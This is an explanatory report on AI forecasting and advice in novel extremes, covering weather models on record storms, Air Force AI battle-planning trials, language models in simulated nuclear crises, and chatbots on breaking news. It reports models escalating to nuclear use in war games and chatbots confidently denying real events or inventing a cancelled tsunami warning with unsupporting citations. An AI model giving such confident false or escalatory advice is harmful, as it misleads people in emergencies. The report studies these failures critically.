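The researchers also removed strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data. These models did much better, predicting strengthening for every storm tested in that basin, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5. In the western Pacific, the model matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13 storms. Training on strong storms in one ocean could therefore partly make up for missing ones in another.

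The reduced training data contained many strong storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, whereas tropical cyclones draw energy from condensing water vapour. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two types, so what the model learned from one did not carry over to the other. Similar events helped the model only if the same process drove them.

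A second test came from a real flood in April 2024, when an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, had predicted less than 33.

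The researchers then trained GraphCast further on data altered to cap rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres, leaving Dubai's own data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The flood was new to Dubai, but GraphCast had evidently learned about such heavy rain from comparable storms elsewhere in its training data. The test was harsh because the altered data taught the model false rainfall amounts instead of just leaving out the heavy storms. But its result agrees with that of the cyclone experiment, which did leave storms out.

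GraphCast also predicted too little rain before its forecasts reached the limit of its training data. Five days ahead, it predicted 30 to 60 millimetres for five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type, each of which brought at least 90 millimetres in 12 hours. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to how such models smooth out small-scale detail.

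### Records for heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared existing models on real record-breaking events. The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, along with the operational versions of the first two. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

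A record here means a temperature or wind speed in one grid cell that went beyond the most extreme value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather in 2020, though Pangu-Weather did not for temperature. For record-breaking events, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The same was true in 2018.

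The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. If a place's old record is 38 degrees, a model that could not predict anything higher would be at least five degrees too low when the temperature reached 43, and at least seven too low when it reached 45. Zhang and colleagues found that the real models behaved as if they had such a limit, though a softer one. HRES underestimated heat and wind only mildly as the margin grew, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant.

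### A fairer comparison for newer models

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison may have been unfair to the AI models. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If a city is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, the model's best forecast is 39, which is below an existing record of 40. HRES calculates one possible course of events, so it can forecast 42. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the type of forecast rather than its quality. But Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, so averaging may not explain all of it.

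Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. They tested two newer AI models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

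The AI models also gave more accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better. A simple statistical correction to ECMWF's forecasts improved their score by 14% and reduced the share of records they missed entirely to about the AI models' level.

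The ranking depended partly on which data the forecasts were checked against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the researchers used ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble did better than the AI models on records at some lead times. They therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models were ahead again, by 10% and 7% three days out. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every ECMWF forecast.

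Newer models have therefore narrowed the gap on heat records and probably reversed it, but the study covers one year and does not test cold or wind. Its records are also local: a temperature London has never had is ordinary in many other places, so the models may have learned from those places, as GraphCast did for Dubai. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out failures on events further from the training data.

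### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Newer AI models are especially good at predicting where a cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds. The large-scale winds that steer a storm are common in the training data, but extreme winds near its centre are rare, and global data are too coarse to show them fully.

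Google DeepMind built another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, to address this. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained it on global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speed better than HAFS, a high-resolution US model designed for hurricanes.

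The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center tested them with partners first. The table gives average forecast errors for the Atlantic that season, taken from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Position errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

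| Forecast | Position, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Wind, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| HAFS | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| GFS (main US global model) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |

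Google DeepMind's model was clearly the best at predicting position up to three days ahead, and about as good as the official forecast for wind. The official forecasters could consult it, so the first two rows are not independent. Two people co-wrote both the report and Google DeepMind's paper, although the errors come from archived forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the model again did very well on position, but its three-day wind error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast.

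The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season included three Category 5 hurricanes, one of which, Melissa, struck Jamaica on October 28. Four days earlier, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the National Hurricane Center's official forecast showed a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica. According to NOAA, the center's parent agency, the forecast position at landfall was within 11 nautical miles of the actual one. Google DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's path better than any other individual model. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means* reports that the physics-based GFS kept predicting a turn out to sea and that its five-day error averaged more than 500 miles.

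Google DeepMind and the center's Wallace Hogsett told reporters not to draw broad conclusions from one storm, according to KION. Melissa also doesn't show whether the model can extrapolate, because its training data included earlier Category 5 storms. None of these newer studies repeated the experiment of retraining a model without the strongest storms.

Partial results for 2026 show the same pattern. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to September 6, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific more accurately than the official forecasts and any other publicly available model.

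### Deciding on an evacuation

An official usually has to order an evacuation before anyone can be sure where the storm will go. The hurricane center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive. Suppose an evacuation costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the storm hits. Evacuating is worthwhile if the probability of a hit, p, is high enough that

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If a disaster would cause losses 50 times the cost of evacuating, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify evacuation. A model that underestimates rare outcomes, giving a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%, can therefore change the decision. In an ensemble of 50 forecasts, 2% is a single forecast, which is a weak basis for evacuating a city. WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 forecasts, which estimate small probabilities better. But more forecasts from the same model can't correct a weakness they all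 share, as the mistaken forecasts for Hurricane Lee showed.

Comparing independent models helps more. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of r between them, averaging the forecasts multiplies the typical error by the square root of (1 + r) / 2. The error falls by only about 3% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 19% when it is 0.3. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors were often less correlated with those of physics-based models than those models' errors were with one another. Adding their model to the average of models that the hurricane center uses reduced position errors by 28% and wind errors by 6%.

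Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they shared training data. Three AI models that predict a moderate storm may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, the men on the Vincennes who agreed that the airliner was descending may have been repeating a single error. WeatherNext Cyclones also starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, so an error in that estimate could distort both its forecast and the one from ECMWF's own model.

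When AI and physics-based models disagree, the forecaster has a reason to look closer but does not know which is right. For Melissa, GFS was the outlier and was wrong, and anyone who waited because of it would have lost time. In a storm stronger than any in the training data, a lone physics-based model might be right. New measurements from aircraft may show which forecast is better. If they cannot arrive in time and the outlying forecast is the more dangerous one, officials can at least open shelters and get buses ready, since both steps are easy to undo.

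The forecaster should also check how close the storm is to the most extreme cases in the training data, first for that place and then for the same kind of storm anywhere. If the storm would break only a local record, the AI forecast still deserves considerable weight. If it would exceed every comparable storm, physics-based models deserve more weight. The forecaster has to include current observations and physics-based forecasts in this check, because an AI model with a soft limit may keep its forecast within the range of its training data. The check also has to cover combinations of conditions. Before the Dubai flood, the wind and humidity were each within their local range, but together they carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north.

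Forecasts of a storm's strength call for more caution than forecasts of its position. Even the best five-day strength forecasts in the table were off by about 20 knots on average, roughly one hurricane category, so a town in the likely path should prepare for a stronger storm than predicted.

Emergency services can also practise on storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. Forecasters could run several models on such storms before the season starts and see where the forecasts diverge. However, the altered storm itself came from a weather model, so it might share some of the weaknesses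 the exercise is meant to find.

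## AI planners and advisers in military exercises

Military planners rarely get feedback as clear as that of hurricane forecasters, who learn within days whether a storm went where the model predicted. Commanders carry out only a few of the plans their staffs write and never learn how the others would have gone. Exercises provide some of this missing feedback. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build AI planning tools and the Air Force compares the results with the work of human crews.

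The tools produce courses of action, which are plans for who does what, when and with what means. Staff can check much of a plan against known facts, such as an aircraft's range. Researchers have also had language models lead imaginary countries through nuclear crises, where no comparable facts show whether a threat or a concession was the right move.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the first experiment, AI made planning about seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The second, DASH-2, took place in July 2025 and dealt with choosing the best available weapon for each target. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

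Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the type of sensor the weather required. A plan with that error can have the right aircraft and weapon and a sensible route, but leave the crew unable to find the target through cloud.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that the tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. The two accounts are compatible, because human plans contain errors too. In one case, adding a single missing rule to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so that one omission had made at least a fifth of the tool's output invalid. Ten plans from the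 same tool may all share a flaw, as forecasts from one weather model can.

The tools' speed also matters less once someone has to check their plans. The tools produced each plan 400 times faster than the staff did, but if checking takes one minute per plan, ten AI plans take about ten minutes in all, and the advantage shrinks to roughly fivefold. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be wrong, and no crew could find them all in time. Automation bias then becomes a danger, because tired people might just pick a solution that looks good.

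### Unfamiliar problems in DASH-3

The third experiment, in September 2025, is the most relevant to novelty because the Air Force chose problems that would take people outside their normal training. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes some fairly standard problems, such as planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and some unusual ones, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. The human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and six companies supplied AI tools.

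The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The human planners typically took about 19 minutes. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools took less than a minute to weigh risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces.

The experiment put the human participants at a disadvantage by design. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw it, told Breaking Defense that the organisers gave them one hour and deliberately put them under pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other domains, such as the sea and the electromagnetic spectrum. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified imitations of the systems and data they knew,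 because getting new software approved for the real ones could take months.

Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which set out the commander's aims and included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with each one's chance of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this, while the best tools retained all of it. But the developers of the top-scoring tool had first adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written passages into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the tool and this preparation. In a sudden emergency, nobody may have time to do that work. A human crew would also plan better if someone had first turned the 20 pages into a clear checklist.

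The headline also compares the best of six tools with typical human output, and picking the winner after scoring makes it look better than it is. Suppose all six tools produce valid plans 85% of the time in the long run, and the Air Force scores 20 plans from each. Luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 94% on average. Selection probably does not explain a gap as wide as 97% against 48%, but a commander should not expect 97% from whichever tool is installed. Neither account gives the other tools' scores. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

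The comparison is still relevant to emergencies, because crews face unfamiliar problems with only an hour to solve them and no specialist in the room. A tool that gets most plans right could help them a great deal. But if an experienced electronic warfare officer is available, the tool should be compared with that officer rather than with the airman who has two years' training.

The problems were much less new to the tools than to the people. A drifting ship was an odd thing to protect, but the aircraft sent to do it still burned fuel at the usual rate, and the missiles worked as the spreadsheet described. The tools had to combine known parts in an unusual way, and they had a reliable description of each part. The situation would have been novel for them if the briefing had been wrong in a way that changed the right plan, for example because the enemy had a new jammer that defeated a missile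 listed as dependable. Tools that recalled the spreadsheet perfectly would then have repeated the error in every plan. A person who had worked with jammers might have noticed the problem.

DASH-3 did not test for that. It also did not fully test how the tools dealt with weather, which some of them had mishandled in DASH-2. The simulation could not model weather properly, so people added its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for developing a plan that crews can execute.

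### Changing the rules in 2026

The Air Force continued the series in 2026. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. The Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run as it happened, first without the companies' tools and then with them.

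Henley reports that the tools can significantly speed up the steps from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figures for speed or for the share of valid plans. The reported findings are mostly about the people using the tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, said that air and space crews face the same mental demands and that a well-designed tool can free some of their attention. In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) had reported faster decisions in a related Air Force test. These accounts don't show whether the 97% from DASH-3 holds up under harder conditions.

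A rule change comes closer to novelty for a model, because it may forbid a plan that was valid a minute earlier. An announced change is still easier to handle than one that the tool or its users must discover. Ohlund also said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", in which crews weigh trade-offs against an opponent who responds. The Air Force will need a measure other than the share of valid plans for these problems, since a workable plan can still be a bad choice.

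### Simulated nuclear crises

That difficulty is greatest in a nuclear crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a language model could still shape the options that reach a leader. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study, tested five models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, each running eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use.

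*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the declared intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally changed a nuclear-level choice to a more extreme one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

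The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from lower levels. The 95% figure may be somewhat too high, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike on a military target, so a side that only made the threat would count as having reached tactical use.

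No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, since the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats, such as an imminent nuclear attack. However, real emergencies often combine a short deadline with a grave threat.

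A different method gives much lower rates. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models written scenarios and asked each to pick one option from a list, with no opponent and no later turns. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of the contrast comes from what each study counts. An average game in Payne's simulation contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include at least one use. A small risk per piece of advice can therefore become large over a long crisis in which leaders keep asking for more advice. But 95% of Payne's games included nuclear use, and an opponent who keeps escalating probably explains much of the remaining difference.

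Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, reshuffling the options each time. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that the model might give the opposite answer next time. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers would not show that the advice was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

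### Experts in the same game

One possible standard for judging AI advice is comparison with human experts. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played it separately by simulating teams of the same kind. Players first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

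The models broadly resembled the experts. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were no closer to expert behaviour. In one alarming difference from the experts, GPT-3.5 became more likely to open fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because protecting American lives and the ships ranked above avoiding escalation.

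The simulated discussions were also poor. The imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers stressed that they had to debate. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did. A leader who asked such a model to play a panel of advisers with different views would have got the same view from each adviser.

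In other games, AI has been less aggressive than people. In the Taiwan Strait exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively. Whether a model is more aggressive than people seems to depend on the model, the people and the game. Neither study can show whether the people or the AI made better decisions. Lamparth and colleagues designed their scenario to have no best action, so a model that differs from the experts has not necessarily made a mistake.

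### Scoring, prompts and make-believe

In Payne's games, the side that took the more forceful action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would usually lose ground, so the models' refusal to concede may have been sensible play rather than a sign of how they would advise a real government. Still, the rules did not dictate every choice. GPT-5.2 held back in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all. A real staff could create the same incentive by giving a model a goal such as holding territory and leaving out the damage a nuclear war would do.

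The wording of the scenarios also favored aggression. One told the models that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and another that all options must be considered. Payne responds to a related objection, that the Cold War setting had primed the models, by noting that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently in identical situations. This shows that the text did not determine the outcome by itself, but it could still have made all three more aggressive.

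Other experiments show how much wording can matter. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Naming the country the model was advising had a larger effect, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and doctrines. An effect of language is harder to defend. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

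Changing a model's instructions or settings can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B. They cut its average escalation score by 48% by reducing the randomness of its output, and by 57% by telling it to think about ways to de-escalate. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that the early findings describe particular settings rather than fixed traits of the technology. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because backing down can be a mistake, and a prompt that reliably makes a model gentler would do so even then. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their measure ignores whether a country achieved its aims.

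A further objection is that the models may have been responding to signs that the scenario was a game. Turn limits and territory scores are such signs, and a model may behave differently without them. Lamparth and colleagues found that stressing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing did not change the results. This is weak reassurance, since those models are old and the instruction was about the simulated players, not about whether the crisis was real. Human players also know that a war game is a game, so their choices are uncertain evidence of what they would do in a real crisis. The simulations are more useful for finding ways advice can go wrong, such as a sudden change near a deadline, than for estimating how often it would go wrong in a real crisis.

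### What a staff can check

An officer can check some parts of an AI plan in seconds with a calculator, without trusting the tool or knowing how it made the plan. For example, a plan might send an aircraft to a target 450 miles away and back without refuelling. If the aircraft has fuel for 1,000 miles and the rules require it to keep 150 miles' worth in reserve, it can use only 850 miles' worth on a 900-mile trip, so the plan fails. The officer can check a missile's range or the time at which two aircraft should meet in the same way. These checks also make AI plans usable in unfamiliar situations, where the tool has no track record, as long as the aircraft still burns fuel at the usual rate.

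Software can do some of this checking. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* joins a language model to a physics-based military simulator, so users can explore plans in ordinary language while the simulator works out the results. Such software can check only the constraints on its list, using the data it has. A program that does not compare sensors with the weather will approve the faulty plan from DASH-2, and one with an outdated figure for a missile will approve a plan that cannot work. The people at the scene therefore need to ask which figures the emergency might have changed.

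An adversary's intentions can't be checked this way. Payne could score the models' predictions because the program recorded what both sides chose, and between 51% and 66% of the predictions came close to the opponent's actual move. One failure shows why the rest were hard to get right. Over 18 turns, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, and Gemini concluded that it would again stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. The earlier turns fit both a player who would never strike and one who would strike only when time ran out, so reading them more carefully could not have shown which kind GPT-5.2 was.

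Real adversaries make this harder by hiding their plans and reacting to what the other side does. Feedback is poor even afterwards. If a country makes a threat and its rival withdraws, the threat may have worked, or the rival may have been about to withdraw anyway. There is also little history to train on, since no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter write that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight. People who have dealt with the adversary for years may well have an advantage, but the crew of the Vincennes also misread an aircraft's purpose, and experts' long-range political forecasts have a poor record. Because there is no good way to check judgments about intentions, there is reason to doubt confident advice about them, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

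Military staff can separate the observations in an AI model's advice from its inferences. A satellite image may confirm that a rival has moved bombers to a forward base, but the claim that the rival is about to attack is an inference. Forecasters can test a hurricane model's probabilities against many past storms, but there is no comparable set of past cases for testing a model's estimate that a rival has a 20% chance of attacking. If two readings of the rival's intentions are plausible, the safer plan is one that would be tolerable under both, such as moving forces out of reach without firing. A plan that works only if the model has interpreted the rival correctly is a gamble, even if its logistics are sound.

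## Chatbots asked about emergencies newer than their training data

Anyone can look up whether a tsunami warning is in effect. A resident who asks a chatbot whether to evacuate mostly needs to know this, because the right response, moving inland or uphill, has not changed in years. But the warning may be ten minutes old, and the model behind the chatbot was trained on text that ended months or years earlier.

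### How a true event can look false

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The model has no information about later events unless a person or a search program adds it to the prompt. The cutoff is approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

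*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. It measured bits per byte, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. Bits per byte began to rise around each model's training cutoff and was higher for later events. A model trained on modern text showed no such rise. A model can give an invented event as low a probability as a real one missing from its training data, so low probability alone doesn't show that an event is invented.

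Without a live search, a chatbot can judge a report only by how plausible it is in light of older text. Suppose that text suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance that a foreign army will capture a particular president this week, and that people are 100 times as likely to ask about the capture if it has happened. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it happened are

1/9,999 × 100 ≈ 1/100.

To the chatbot, the capture still looks about 99% likely to be false, no matter how many people have just watched it on television. A search can provide much stronger evidence, but in the first hours it may find conflicting reports, or an old page about a similar event that the chatbot presents as current.

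### Denying the capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Its training data ended in September 2024. Perplexity, which advertises real-time web content, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that any sensational claims were probably misinformation. It said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but didn't answer a question about that morning. Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

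Wired said the wrong answers were expected, given the training cutoff dates. Columbia Journalism Review disagreed because, when its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it gave a correct answer drawn from a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably had not searched the web the first time. The two tests do not show when the error stopped, or whether other users were getting correct answers all along.

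Chatbots don't run a search for every question because searching costs money and slows the reply. An automated system decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, using rules that the companies don't disclose. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. If the system flagged the question because it sounded far-fetched, it did less checking on a question that especially needed it.

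### A tsunami warning that was still in force

A chatbot can have information about an emergency and still get its current status wrong, as happened after the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time on July 29. That evening, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, about the danger.

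The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled its warning at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The waves had not reached the islands by then, and the center did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after making the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours could have received opposite instructions. It is unclear how long the false answers continued.

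Grok cited sources, which suggests that it had searched, but the sources did not support its answer. Its training cutoff cannot explain the error, since it had information about both the earthquake and the warning. The answer gave an exact time, named an authority and included a reason, all of which usually make a claim more credible.

Users also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google responded that Search updates automatically as new information appears, and that it was by then showing a dedicated alert. The waves did no major damage, so the mistakes had no known victims. The material available to any search that night was poor. AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views before moderators could respond, as Beaty (2025) describes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

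### Official chatbots and war footage

An official chatbot may also lack the facts people need. In May 2025, the California governor's office promoted a chatbot from the state's fire agency, Cal Fire, as a source of "near-real-time emergency information". The Markup's *California’s fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports tests in which the chatbot failed to describe a fire's containment accurately and couldn't tell users about evacuation orders. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency should instead have connected its website directly to the counties' emergency systems. That would remove one source of error, because the website could display evacuation orders without having to interpret them.

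Chatbots make many similar errors about wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok's attempts to verify claims were often inaccurate or contradictory. In February 2026, the British fact-checker Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok identified a fire near Glasgow's main station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and Grok and two Gemini models said a gas explosion in Russia had happened in Belfast.

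Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing. Some answers improved, often because the chatbots found its articles, but others did not. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor, perhaps because his election was newer than its training data. These figures do not give an error rate because Full Fact counted only the mistakes. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products, and Google said its website gave correct answers when the company retested the claims.

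### Accuracy on same-day news

For a larger test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports in six languages between February 9 and 22, 2026, and put them to six chatbots, mostly within a day of publication. With search on, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly and the weakest, the older GPT-4o mini, 69.0%. Chatbots have become much better at this since 2022, when the best search-assisted systems scored about 60% on a similar but easier test.

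Much of that accuracy came from search. When the researchers turned it off for questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. With search on, over 70% of errors occurred because a chatbot found nothing relevant or relied on a source with different details. Failed searches were especially common for local events and lesser-known names. Chatbots are therefore likely to be less accurate than the headline figures suggest when asked about something as local as an evacuation order for a few streets.

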